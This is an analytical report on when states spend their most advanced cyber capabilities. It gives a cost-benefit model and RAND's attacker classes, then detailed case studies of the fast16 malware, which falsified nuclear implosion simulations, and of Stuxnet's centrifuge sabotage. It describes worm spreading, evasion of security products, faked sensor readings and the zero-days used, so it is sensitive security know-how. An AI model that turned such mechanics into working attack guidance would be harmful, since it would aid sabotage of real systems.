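# Operations where states used their most advanced cyber capabilities on high-value targets

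## What it means for a state to spend an advanced cyber capability

States break into computers to steal information, to follow people and, more rarely, to damage machinery. Most of this work needs only simple methods, such as a deceptive email or a flaw the victim has not fixed. In a few known operations, the attackers used far more advanced tools. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. The Equation Group hid espionage tools inside disk drives. FORCEDENTRY was an iPhone exploit that a private firm sold to governments, and Operation Triangulation put spyware on the iPhones of staff at the security company Kaspersky. Two more cases became public in 2026. The fast16 malware falsified engineering calculations, and Coruna was a set of tools, related to Triangulation's, that criminals eventually obtained.

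In this report, a capability is a tool, technique or form of access that lets an attacker do something others cannot, together with the people and infrastructure behind it. A state spends a capability when it uses it in an operation and so risks having it discovered and losing it for later operations. The known cases give some idea of when states think that risk is worth taking. They are also relevant to a newer kind of target, the weights of frontier AI models, which are the numbers learned in training that hold a model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

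### How a break-in works

A vulnerability is a weakness in software or hardware, usually caused by a mistake. An exploit is code that uses the weakness, for instance to run the attacker's commands on another person's machine. Not every vulnerability yields an exploit. According to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study of the exploit trade, a researcher who finds a bug still has to determine whether it does anything useful, whether it works reliably, whether it might alert the victim, and how many versions of the product it affects.

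A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker does not know of or has not yet fixed, so called because the maker has had zero days to repair it. Once a patch is out, the flaw works only against people who have not installed it, though there may still be many of them. In its study of how to protect model weights, the US policy research organisation RAND (2024) gives the example of the password manager LastPass. The intruders started by exploiting a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer, for which a patch had been available for more than two years.

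One exploit is rarely enough to break into a modern phone or browser, because parts of the software run behind separate barriers. Attackers then need an exploit chain, a sequence of exploits that each get past one layer of the device's defences. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, describes a chain against Android phones that used three flaws. One was in the part of the Chrome browser that draws web pages. Another, in a graphics library, let the attackers run code in Chrome's separate graphics process. The last was in the graphics driver, which runs in the core of the operating system. If the maker fixes any one of these flaws, the attackers have to find a substitute.

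A zero-click attack needs no action by the victim. It can begin with a message that the phone processes automatically on arrival, whereas a chain that begins in the browser usually requires the victim to open a page.

After the break-in, the implant stays on the device. It is malicious software that takes orders from the attacker's servers. Careful operators may first send a validator, a small program that checks whether the infected device belongs to the intended target, before sending better tools. Some implants sit in firmware, the built-in software that runs a component such as a hard drive. Firmware lies beneath the operating system, so reinstalling the operating system does not remove these implants.

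Some systems have an air gap, meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. Someone has to carry the malware across, for example on a USB stick. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for the most sensitive AI models, with the weights in even more isolated enclaves inside it.

Attribution, finally, means working out who was behind an attack, and it often fails. Google's analysts tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 and could tie only 42 of them to anyone, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. Governments seldom admit to attacks. Paulson and Griffin's *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict* noted that none had formally taken responsibility for Stuxnet.

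### Three costs

To use a capability, a state spends resources on building it and running the operation, and it loses the tool if somebody finds it.

DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees said that building a zero-day exploit against a widely used product takes six to eighteen months of full-time work. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, found a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The 22 days start once the flaw has been found. The longer estimate appears to include the search, and it concerns products that their makers have hardened since the RAND study.

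States can also buy zero-days, which RAND reports have market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million each. In 2025, for the first time in Google's records, Charrier and colleagues traced more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to traditional state espionage groups.

States spend most of this money before they choose a particular target. RAND therefore argues that for a state that already has the exploit, servers and staff, the marginal cost of one more attack is far below the full cost, because it can reuse the same assets many times. Security planners tend to price an attack at what its parts would cost to develop or buy, say $500,000 for a Chrome exploit, so they may wrongly conclude that it is too expensive to be worthwhile for any attacker.

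The operation itself takes operators' time, new servers, work to fit the implant to the victim's systems and perhaps an agent with physical access. The resources needed can be modest for an exploit that works the same way on millions of phones, but very large for a one-off industrial plant.

The loss of a capability is harder to see in a budget. When a victim or a security firm finds an exploit, the software's maker patches the flaw, antivirus companies learn to recognise the implant, and planned operations that relied on either have to stop or start again. RAND notes that the owner of an exploit for widely used software has already paid the fixed cost, but each use may compromise an exploit that would have worked elsewhere. Part of the capability survives discovery, because the engineers keep their skills and the exploit still works on unpatched machines.

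A state also gives up less by using a tool that might soon have become useless anyway. The flaws in RAND's earlier study had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years, Federal Times reported. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites evidence that outsiders independently rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws in Chrome and Firefox within three years. But more recently, DeSombre Bernsen reported that such "bug collisions" are becoming more common and that brokers may pass one exploit to several customers, so a government can almost never be sure that it alone has a given capability. Charrier and colleagues expect AI to help both attackers and defenders find flaws faster.

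### When the best tool is worth using

Axelrod and Iliev built a formal model of this trade-off. They describe a tool by two probabilities. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner leaves it alone. Stealth, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if the owner uses it now. Each year brings stakes of some size, s, which the owner cannot foresee, though the owner knows how likely each size is. Let H be the value of holding the tool and d the discount on next year's gains (0.9 in their examples). Using the tool now then brings s + dSH, and waiting brings dPH, so use is better when

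s > d(P − S)H

The right-hand side is the price of spending the tool: the added chance of losing it, multiplied by its discounted future value.

In the model's example, the stakes are set by the roll of a die, so they are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 6. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.4, the tool is worth 5.77 to an owner who times its use well. The stakes must exceed about 2.1 to justify using it, so the owner should act on a roll of 3 or more. A tool with perfect persistence and a stealth of 0.5 is worth saving for a roll of at least 4. If persistence is only 0.1, the owner should use the tool at once, whatever the roll. Higher stealth also favors earlier use. When stealth equals persistence, using the tool makes it no less likely to survive, so any stakes justify it. Waiting is more worthwhile when a few rare events matter far more than the rest.

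Paulson and Griffin think the model is a good start but incomplete. They argue that stakes are hard to measure because everything looks high-stakes in a polarised political setting. They also say the model lacks an explicit term for losses after discovery, such as the harm to US–German relations from the alleged bugging of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. In their version, the owner should deploy the tool immediately or never if gains and losses stay steady or fade at a constant rate. Waiting can be better when future gains fluctuate unpredictably.

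Both models set using a tool against not using it. A state with a real target usually has another option, which is to try something cheaper. The following rule adds that option. It is a device made up for comparing the cases here, and none of these authors proposed it. The best tool is worth using when

(p1 − p0)V > c + qL

V is the value of success. The chance of success is p1 with the best tool and p0 with the cheapest workable one. The best tool costs c more to operate. Using it here raises the chance of losing it by q, which corresponds to P − S above, and L is the value of the later operations that would be lost with it. The cost of building the tool is left out because the state has paid it either way.

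Suppose a government is about to negotiate a gas contract and would gain $100 million from reading the other side's instructions. A zero-click exploit chain against the chief negotiator's phone has an 80 percent chance of success, and a deceptive email has a 30 percent chance. The chain costs $2 million more to run. Using it also raises the chance of losing it by 20 percentage points, and the later operations that depend on it are worth $150 million. The chain's higher chance of success is worth 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million. Its added expected cost is $2 million plus 0.2 × $150 million, or $32 million. The expected gain exceeds the expected cost, so the government should use the chain.

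If the negotiator is careless and the email works 60 percent of the time, the left side falls to $20 million and the email becomes the better choice, even though the prize is the same. With the original odds, the chain stops being worthwhile once the prize drops below $64 million. A high-value target therefore justifies the best tool only when the cheaper method is also unlikely to work.

L varies widely between states. RAND distinguishes an attacker with two zero-days from one with fifty, mainly because the one with fifty can defeat defences that would stop the other. The attacker with fifty also loses less when one flaw is exposed. RAND notes that Chinese law helps to build such a stock by requiring people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the maker.

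The rule has no separate term for the diplomatic harm that concerned Paulson and Griffin. If the victim would be equally angry about either tool and equally likely to learn of it, that harm doesn't affect the choice between them, though it still counts in the earlier decision whether to attack. If the better tool is also less likely to reveal its owner, that advantage belongs on the left side of the rule, as part of the gain from using it.

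Nobody outside the agencies knows the values of these terms, and the agencies themselves may only be guessing. The rule is useful for identifying which facts about a case matter, and in which direction.

### How much effort a state can bring

RAND sorts attacks on computer systems into five operational capacity classes, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money used in a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full definitions. The figures below are the rough upper end of each class.

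| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but good access | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
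| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

The budget covers only the marginal cost of the specific operation. In OC4 and OC5, it comes on top of existing infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications. The top states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. That order of magnitude is believable, since RAND cites a press report that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though some of these may not have been OC4. OC5 covers only the handful of operations that are the most capable states' highest priorities. At the budget ceilings, one OC5 operation costs as much as a hundred OC4 operations.

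RAND treats the classes as thresholds along a continuum and pairs each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it. A class describes the effort behind an operation rather than the tool used, so an OC5 team may get in with a stolen password if one is available, and an OC4 team may spend a zero-day.

### What to ask of each case

The same questions apply to every operation in the sections that follow:

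- What was the target, and what was success worth to the attacker?
- What was the way in, and would a cheaper one have worked?
- Which flaws did the attackers use, and how many were zero-days?
- How much custom engineering did this one target require?
- What restraint did the attackers show, for instance by checking victims with a validator or limiting the spread of the malware?
- Who discovered the operation, and after how long?
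- What became of the tools, and did anyone else get hold of them?

The public record includes only operations that somebody discovered. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the public cases may be a poor guide to how often such tools stay hidden.

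## fast16: malware that falsified engineering calculations

fast16 is Windows malware that changed the results of engineering software while the software was running. Its known components date from 2005, but nobody explained its purpose in public until April 2026, when Vitaly Kamluk and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade published their analysis, SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026). A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified the calculations as simulations of explosives compressing uranium, which engineers use to design nuclear weapons. The malware probably came from the United States or an ally, and the target was probably Iran, though nobody has proved either.

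### The carrier and how it spread

The malware arrived as a program called svcmgmt.exe, which the researchers call the carrier. It looked like an ordinary Windows background service. Most of its logic was in encrypted scripts written in Lua, a small programming language that developers embed in larger programs. Because the carrier contained a Lua engine, the malware's developers could add functions without rebuilding the program. The carrier also contained a driver, which did the sabotage, and a small component that noted new network connections.

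How the attackers reached the first computer at a site is unknown. From there the carrier spread by itself:

1. It searched the Windows settings database for traces of 18 security products. If it found one, it did not install itself unless an operator had overridden the check.
2. It listed the other computers it could reach and kept only those with internal network addresses.
3. It copied itself to each of them through the shared folders that Windows provides for administrators, and started the copy as a service.
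4. It slept for a set time and began again.

The worm needed no software exploit to spread. SentinelOne found that it relied on weak or default administrator passwords, and Symantec adds that it used the access rights of whoever was logged on. Neither company reports a zero-day. The worm spread only to internal addresses, which also kept copies off the wider internet, where a security company might have found one.

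### How the driver altered a calculation

The driver, fast16.sys, ran in the core of the operating system. It loaded at startup and placed itself between the disk and the rest of Windows, so it could alter a program's code as the computer read it into memory. Once the desktop appeared, the driver checked every program file for a text marker left by Intel's compiler, a tool that turns source code into a runnable file. The attackers evidently knew that their target software carried this marker.

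In the files that passed, the driver searched for sequences of instructions listed in a table of 101 rules. When it found one, it either recorded a memory address or diverted the program into the driver's own code. Most of the replacement code only redirected the program. One larger block, which did arithmetic on floating-point numbers (the format computers use for numbers with fractions), falsified the results.

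An engineer who got an odd result might rerun the calculation on a second computer. The carrier had probably infected that machine too, so it would give the same wrong answer. To get a different answer, which might have exposed the sabotage, the engineer would have needed a computer outside the network or one with a security product that had kept the carrier away.

### From three candidate programs to a uranium core

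Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade did not have the software that the driver was meant to alter, so they turned the driver's rules into search patterns and ran them over a large collection of programs from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and all were tools for precise calculation. The strongest matches pointed to three products: LS-DYNA 970, which simulates crashes, impacts and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese suite for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese system for modelling water.

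Matching two of the 101 rules is weak evidence that a program was a target, since unrelated programs can contain similar instructions. Most of the PKPM files that SentinelOne lists date from 2009 to 2014, years after the driver was built, so the attackers cannot have written rules for them. Those files may still share code with older versions.

A few days later, Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026) analyzed the arithmetic. The routine first waited for the simulation to reach a certain stage, using a threshold that involved a factor of five. It then left low input values unchanged, reduced the result linearly for middle values, and replaced high values with a fixed false result. The configuration contained numbers such as 19.0, 48.0 and 60.0, but Reversemode could not tell what they measured. It considered LS-DYNA a likely target and guessed that the routine made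 some material look stronger than it was.

Symantec confirmed LS-DYNA as a target and added AUTODYN, a similar program that the first report had not named. It did not confirm PKPM or MOHID as targets, but noted that some of the rules could belong to other simulation programs. The routines for LS-DYNA and AUTODYN first check the user's chosen equation of state, the formula that relates a material's pressure to its density. They continue only if the choice includes a formula suited to high explosives, and only after a value in the simulation has risen to five times its starting level. Symantec worked out the units of the density threshold: the tampering starts when the simulated material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre.

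Uranium normally has a density of about 19 g/cm³, so it reaches 30 g/cm³ only under enormous pressure. In an implosion weapon, explosives around a uranium core supply that pressure. Compression makes a neutron released by one splitting nucleus more likely to hit another. When the metal is dense enough, the core becomes supercritical, meaning that the chain reaction grows by itself.

The numbers in the two analyses are consistent. The unexplained 19.0 is close to uranium's normal density, and Symantec gives 48 and 60 as densities at which the reduction reaches its full extent. A few other metals are about as dense as uranium, so the figures alone do not prove which one the engineers were modelling. But there are few reasons outside weapons work to simulate explosives compressing such a dense metal so much, and the nuclear interpretation is now supported by much more than a list of matching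 programs.

### What the engineers would have seen

In LS-DYNA, the malware reduced the stresses that represent pressure inside the metal. It aimed to bring them down to 1 percent of their true value at a density of 60, along a straight line from 30. If ρ is the density, the fraction of the true value that remained was therefore

f = 1 − 0.99 × (ρ − 30) / 30

At a density of 31, the program would report about 97 percent of the true stress, and at 33, about 90 percent. In some AUTODYN versions, the reported share fell along a steeper line. In one, the line was set to reach 10 percent at a density of 40, which gives 73 percent at 33. Another routine cut its output straight to 10 percent.

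*Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran*, by the journalist Kim Zetter in Zero Day, describes the malware's likely purpose. Engineers would see falsely low pressure figures and conclude that the core had not become supercritical, when the true figures showed it had. They might then add explosives or rework their equations to fix a problem that did not exist. David Albright, a physicist who studies Iran's nuclear programme, told Zetter that this would have wasted time and lowered morale. He doubts that the errors ever reached a real device.

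This account may be too simple. When Symantec ran a tampered simulation up to a density of 33, the material came out more compressed than it should have been, which makes sense because metal with less internal pressure is easier to compress. An engineer could have thought the design better than it was from its density, or worse from its pressure. Symantec leaves open whether users saw false failures, false successes or just inconsistent results.

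Albright also thought that a reduction of 1 to 5 percent would not have looked unusual on a graph. By the formula above, the LS-DYNA routine stays within that range only up to a density of about 31.5. Above that density, an expert might well have noticed the reduction.

The order of the rules suggests that somebody noticed a problem. The rules fall into nine or ten groups, each written for a different version of LS-DYNA or AUTODYN, and at least one group for an older version seems to have been added after a group for a newer one. Symantec's explanation is that the engineers blamed the software and went back to an earlier release, which the attackers then targeted as well. If so, the attackers kept learning which version their victims were using, perhaps for years. However, this is an inference from the order of rules in a table, and no victim has confirmed it.

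### Evidence about the attackers and the target

The best clue to the attackers' identity is a list of drivers from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017 along with other stolen tools. NSA operators used the list when a computer they had broken into might already contain malware from another state or a friendly service. It identified friendly drivers and indicated when to pull back. The entry for fast16 had an unusual instruction, "Nothing to see here – carry on". The carrier contains a file path ending in fast16, which led Kamluk and Guerrero-Saade to the driver.

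The entry shows that the NSA knew of fast16 and did not want its operators to worry about it. It does not indicate whether the NSA, another US agency or an allied service built the malware, so Zero Day names the United States, Israel or another ally as the likely maker. The entry is also the best sign that someone used fast16 in a real operation, because operators would hardly need a warning about a driver that existed only in a laboratory.

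The case for Iran is more circumstantial. Albright bases it on the timing, the access the attackers must have had and the focus on uranium, and he says academic publications show that Iranians were using both programs in that period. He does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. SentinelOne also pointed to reporting on Iran's use of LS-DYNA. According to The Hacker News (2026), a report from Albright's Institute for Science and International Security (2024) examined 157 academic publications for signs of such modelling. But the report concerns work done after 2016, so it is weak evidence about 2005.

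Another difficulty is that US intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003, two years before the known version of fast16 was compiled. Israeli and German intelligence agencies have long held that Iran resumed the work in 2005. Albright believes it continued on a much smaller scale, mostly as computer simulation. That would have made the simulations more important to Iran and more attractive to sabotage. Even if the US agencies were right, the attackers may have believed in 2005 that the programme was active.

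The Chinese security company Antiy accepts the technical work but objects to how SentinelOne presented it. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* (2026) first disputes the claim that fast16 came five years before Stuxnet. That count runs to Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, but Stuxnet's makers were already preparing it in 2005. Antiy is right about this, and Zetter also treats the two operations as contemporaries.

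More seriously, Antiy claims that SentinelOne's report was psychological warfare, meant to frighten Iran with American capabilities while avoiding saying outright that the United States was responsible. The report appeared in April 2026, when negotiations with Iran were close to collapse, and SentinelOne has US government contracts. The timing and the contracts are consistent with Antiy's claim, but Antiy offers no direct evidence of coordination. Antiy also has a quarrel with SentinelOne, one of whose researchers had publicly criticised the terms Antiy uses for American hacking.

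Antiy relied on the first report for its account of the sabotage and treated all three candidate programs as established targets. It concluded that the attack was aimed at nuclear engineering, buildings and water management, and that the errors were often too small to change the first five digits of a result. Symantec's findings support neither the broad range of targets nor the tiny errors.

### What the operation cost

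No budget or staff numbers are public. Vikram Thakur of Symantec called the expertise and human effort involved "massive". The developers needed people who understood how weapons designers simulate an implosion, as well as people who could write Windows drivers and rewrite compiled code. They also needed intelligence about the software on particular computers. Little of this would have helped against another kind of target.

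The means of spreading, by contrast, required few resources. The operation used no known zero-day, so discovery would not have deprived the attackers of an exploit they needed elsewhere. The loss of secrecy would have hurt them more. Thakur says that in 2005 people still mostly trusted their computers, and engineers who caught fast16 would have had reason to stop trusting theirs. If the makers of Stuxnet also made fast16, or worked with those who did, its discovery could have endangered Stuxnet, which also depended on false data.

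That risk shrank with time because the driver does not run on Windows 7 or later and its rules matched only certain versions of the simulation software. By 2026 the tool itself had almost no value. There is no public sign that anyone else reused it, and Symantec does not know whether a modern version exists.

### Twenty years without an explanation

On 8 October 2016, according to The Hacker News, somebody uploaded the carrier to VirusTotal, a website that runs suspicious files through many antivirus products. Zero Day dates the upload to October 2017 and suggests that the uploader may have belonged to the Shadow Brokers. The file attracted almost no attention. Even when SentinelOne published its report, only one antivirus engine on the site flagged it, and with limited confidence.

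Guerrero-Saade learned the name fast16 from the 2017 leak and found the sample in 2019. According to Zetter, he and Kamluk then tried for years to work out what it did, and succeeded with the help of AI. That delay is a more ordinary explanation for the publication date than Antiy's, although somebody may still have chosen the month deliberately.

The victims may never have learned what happened. No government has acknowledged the operation, and nobody has published a list of infected sites or an estimate of how long the malware delayed any weapon. Security companies that had the file still had to notice that it deserved months of work, then find out which programs it altered and what those programs were calculating. SentinelOne suspects that malware collections still hold other important tools that are regarded as old curiosities. In July 2026 it used the fast16 investigation to test whether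 frontier AI models could do the whole analysis on their own. If they can do so cheaply, states will have less reason to expect old samples to stay unexplained.

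## Stuxnet: sabotage of uranium centrifuges behind an air gap

Stuxnet, a contemporary of fast16, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, by taking over the controllers that ran them. Researchers found it in 2010. The recovered versions contain two attacks. One trapped gas in the centrifuges, raising the pressure. The other made the centrifuges spin too fast and, a month later, slowed them almost to a stop.

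Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. Ralph Langner, an industrial control systems specialist whose company analysed the code in 2010, notes in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that several high-ranking officials seemed eager to tell the New York Times reporter David Sanger how clever the operation was.

### A plant that expected its machines to break

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier form of uranium collects near the wall. The gas nearer the centre is then slightly richer in the lighter form, which reactors and weapons need. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many of them in stages to form a cascade. At the time of the attacks, each of Iran's cascades had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. Gas entered at stage 10, which had 24 machines, and the stages became smaller towards the two ends, where the plant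 drew off enriched and depleted uranium.

The centrifuge was the IR-1, an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never made it run reliably. Langner estimates that it performed at best half as well as it should have, probably because Iran lowered the gas pressure to spare the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the machines. But Iran could build IR-1s faster than they broke, so it accepted constant breakage.

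To keep enriching uranium when centrifuges failed, Iran used what Langner calls the cascade protection system. Each centrifuge had three shut-off valves. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, the valves closed to isolate it so engineers could replace it while the cascade kept running. Isolating several centrifuges in one stage raised the gas pressure there, which was dangerous because centrifuges work close to a vacuum. Extra gas puts more stress on the rotor, and at room temperature the gas turns solid at about 100 millibar, roughly a tenth of normal air pressure. Iran therefore fitted each stage with an exhaust valve that opened when a sensor detected too much pressure.

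Iran's cascades were descended from those of Urenco, a European company that had operated its own without any of these valves. Van Dine (2017) observes in *After Stuxnet* that Iran's solution kept the centrifuges running but made the plant's digital systems much more complex, which helped the attackers. The frequent breakdowns also helped hide the sabotage, since the operators were used to seeing centrifuges fail.

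### The first attack: closing the valves

*Stuxnet 0.5*, a 2013 Symantec report by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the oldest known version of Stuxnet. Stuxnet's makers registered a control server in November 2005, and somebody submitted a copy of this version to a malware-scanning service in November 2007.

This version attacked the Siemens S7-417, an industrial controller, which is a small computer that reads sensors and operates valves or motors. Engineers program the S7-417 from a Windows computer with Siemens software called Step 7. Stuxnet infected the Windows computer and replaced the file through which Step 7 communicated with the controller. It could then add its own code to the controller and hide that code from engineers. At Natanz, one S7-417 managed the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges.

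Stuxnet checked that it was in the right plant by reading the labels engineers had given each valve and sensor. A valid label had to name a module between A21 and A28, one of 18 cascades and a position that existed in a cascade of 164 machines. Stuxnet also carried a list of how many centrifuges each stage should contain. It scored the cascades it found and attacked the six with the highest scores. Langner remarked on how detailed the attackers' intelligence about the plant seemed to be.

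The attack then went through these steps, according to McDonald and colleagues:

1. The code waited until the plant was running steadily, which could take about 30 days. Among other conditions, one cascade had to have operated for more than 35 days, or all of them together for more than 297.
2. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and began replaying them, so the control room saw a healthy plant.
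3. It closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each chosen cascade. In the two stages at either end it closed them all, and in the stage where gas entered it closed none. Gas kept flowing in but could not leave.
4. It waited until the pressure near the entry point exceeded five times the expected value, or until a time limit of at most about two hours.
5. It opened most of the other valves for about three minutes, blocked any changes for another seven, and then started again from the first step.

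The exhaust valves should have released the gas as the pressure rose. Langner assumes that Stuxnet prevented this by recalibrating the pressure sensors so that the valves' controllers read any pressure as normal.

Sources disagree about how much damage the attackers intended. McDonald and colleagues write that five times the normal pressure could cause serious damage and even solidify the gas. Langner believes the attackers wanted to wear the rotors out early. Solidified gas would have wrecked hundreds of machines at once, and Iranian engineers would easily have found the cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) also argues that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious. The time limits and the choice of only six cascades are consistent with this view,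 though the pressure threshold suggests that the attackers accepted some risk of a disaster.

Nobody outside the operation knows whether the valve attack worked. A change in the number of centrifuges or stages in a cascade would have made the attack useless, and Iran later made such changes.

### The second attack: changing the rotor speed

By June 2009 the attackers had a new version with a simpler attack on a different part of the plant. Symantec analyzed it in a long dossier, last revised in February 2011.

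The target was now the smaller Siemens S7-315 controller. At Natanz, each S7-315 managed the 164 motors of one cascade through frequency converters, which set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. Stuxnet attacked only if it found at least 33 converters made by Fararo Paya of Tehran or Vacon of Finland.

The code first monitored the converters to check that the motors were running normally, between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It counted up to 60 such readings a minute and needed about 1.1 million, which took roughly 13 days. Two hours later, it raised the frequency to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes and then let normal operation resume. After monitoring for about 27 more days, it lowered the frequency to 2 hertz and then raised it to 1,064 hertz, over a total of 50 minutes. It kept alternating between the two sequences, with about 27 days between them.

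At 1,410 hertz, a rotor turns 84,600 times a minute. A shorter version of Langner's paper, the Langner Group's *To kill a centrifuge*, gives the IR-1's normal speed as 63,000 turns a minute, so Stuxnet made the rotors spin about a third faster, which put more stress on their walls. The slow sequence brought them down to 120 turns a minute. An IR-1 rotor vibrates at certain critical speeds below its normal one and can break each time it passes through one. Slowing it almost to a stop and speeding it up again takes it through each of these speeds twice.

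The Langner Group says that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings only during the valve attack, though many accounts claim that it also did so during the speed attack. During the speed attack, Stuxnet suspended the plant's own control program, so the speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating. A monitoring screen would have continued to show the last normal values, which would not have looked strange because the speed is normally constant.

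This was easier to detect than the replay. An experienced engineer could have noticed that the control program had stopped for up to an hour. Staff in the hall might have heard 164 centrifuges slow down if they had taken off their ear protection. The attackers also left the cascade protection system working, so it could still isolate each broken machine. The Langner Group takes this as further evidence that the attackers did not want to destroy the plant all at once.

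### How the code crossed the air gap

The controllers at Natanz were probably behind an air gap. The early version of Stuxnet spread only inside Step 7 project files, which hold an engineer's program for a controller. When someone opened an infected project, a flaw in Step 7 ran the malware, which then infected other project files on that computer and on any USB drive plugged into it. Stuxnet could therefore spread as engineers moved between computers, but only to computers that had Step 7.

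The attackers may have had an insider. Antiy's *Extracting Defense Principles from Overlooked Details* (2026) cites press investigations reporting that the CIA and Israel's Mossad used a Dutch engineer, Erik van Sabben, to bring the first infection into the plant on a USB drive in 2007. Dutch intelligence had reportedly recruited him earlier, but neither he nor the Dutch service knew the whole plan. He died in a traffic accident in the United Arab Emirates in January 2009. Nothing in the code confirms this account.

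The later versions could spread by themselves through local networks and USB drives. Each copy kept a record of the computers it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to ten original ones. The attackers made those ten infections between June 2009 and May 2010 at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. They targeted one organisation in three separate months. In one case, they infected the first computer only 12 hours after building the malware.

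Langner identifies contractors as the way into Natanz. Their engineers were allowed to connect laptops to the plant's most important systems, and the contractors' own security was surely weaker than the plant's. The attackers only had to infect a contractor's computers and wait for someone to carry the malware inside. Stuxnet then spread from computer to computer until it found one that programmed the right controllers. It probably reached that computer on a USB drive, since such computers are often not connected to any network.

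The air gap made the operation harder. The attackers could not control Stuxnet once it was inside, so they had to build the whole attack into it in advance, including every check and waiting period. They could still send in updates, because infected computers on the same network passed newer versions to one another.

The Langner Group infers from the new ways of spreading that the attackers had lost their direct route into the plant, or that a different contractor, whom they could not reach, looked after the motors. Van Sabben's reported death five months before the new version appeared would fit the first explanation, but it does not explain why the attackers replaced the early version. The copy from November 2007, when he was still alive, already contained an instruction to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The attackers built its successor on 22 June 2009, less than two weeks before that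 date.

### Zero-days, stolen certificates and 100,000 infections

Stuxnet's makers added to its ways of spreading as the operation went on, as the two Symantec reports show:

| Version | First known | Attack | Main ways of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | November 2007 | Valves | Infected Step 7 projects |
| 1.001 | June 2009 | Rotor speed | Step 7 projects, USB drives through the Windows autorun feature, shared folders, a zero-day in the print service, an older Windows flaw |
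| 1.100 | March 2010 | Rotor speed | As before, but with a zero-day in shortcut files in place of autorun |
| 1.101 | April 2010 | Rotor speed | Almost identical to 1.100 |

Symantec counts four zero-days in Microsoft's software. The shortcut flaw let Stuxnet run as soon as someone viewed the contents of an infected USB drive. The print-service flaw let it spread between computers on the same network. The other two gave it administrator rights on a machine it had already entered. Stuxnet also used the flaw in Step 7, which Siemens did not patch until 2012, and a default password in another Siemens product. The Step 7 flaw was also a zero-day by this report's definition.

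The attackers also signed Stuxnet's drivers with stolen certificates of the kind hardware makers use to show Windows that their drivers are genuine. The first certificate belonged to Realtek and the second to JMicron, two Taiwanese companies with offices close together. Symantec suggests that someone may have entered both buildings to steal the certificates.

The attackers may have given up less than the number of zero-days suggests. A criminal program had used the shortcut flaw in November 2008, more than a year before Stuxnet did. A security magazine had published details of the print-service flaw in April 2009, though Microsoft did not fix it until September 2010. The Equation Group's earlier Fanny worm had also used two of the same exploits. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, such flaws have low persistence. Nobody knows whether Stuxnet's makers were aware of the criminals or the magazine.

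Antiy doubts that the target required such advanced capabilities. It argues that Natanz may have had almost no defences behind its air gap, with no security software on some computers and no monitoring of the internal network. Stuxnet went unnoticed there for more than two years, even though it left many visible files on each machine. Antiy admits that it does not know how Iran's computers were set up. If it is right, the zero-days mattered mostly for getting Stuxnet from the contractors to the plant.

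The new methods spread Stuxnet far beyond its target. By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, around 60 percent in Iran. The infected computers connected from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. The March 2010 version caused 69 percent of the infections that Symantec could trace.

Langner thinks contractors carried Stuxnet from Natanz to their other clients, whose contractors took it further. Some of them also linked their networks through private connections over the internet. A popular story holds that a programming error let Stuxnet escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller. Langner says this is impossible because an infected controller holds only the sabotage code, not the part that spreads.

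The attackers set some limits on Stuxnet. It never tried to spread to random internet addresses, it deleted itself from an infected USB drive after three infections, and its later versions were programmed to stop spreading on 24 June 2012. The sabotage code also ran only on controllers that matched the target. But Langner points out that the attackers had no way to switch off the sabotage code on a controller already infected.

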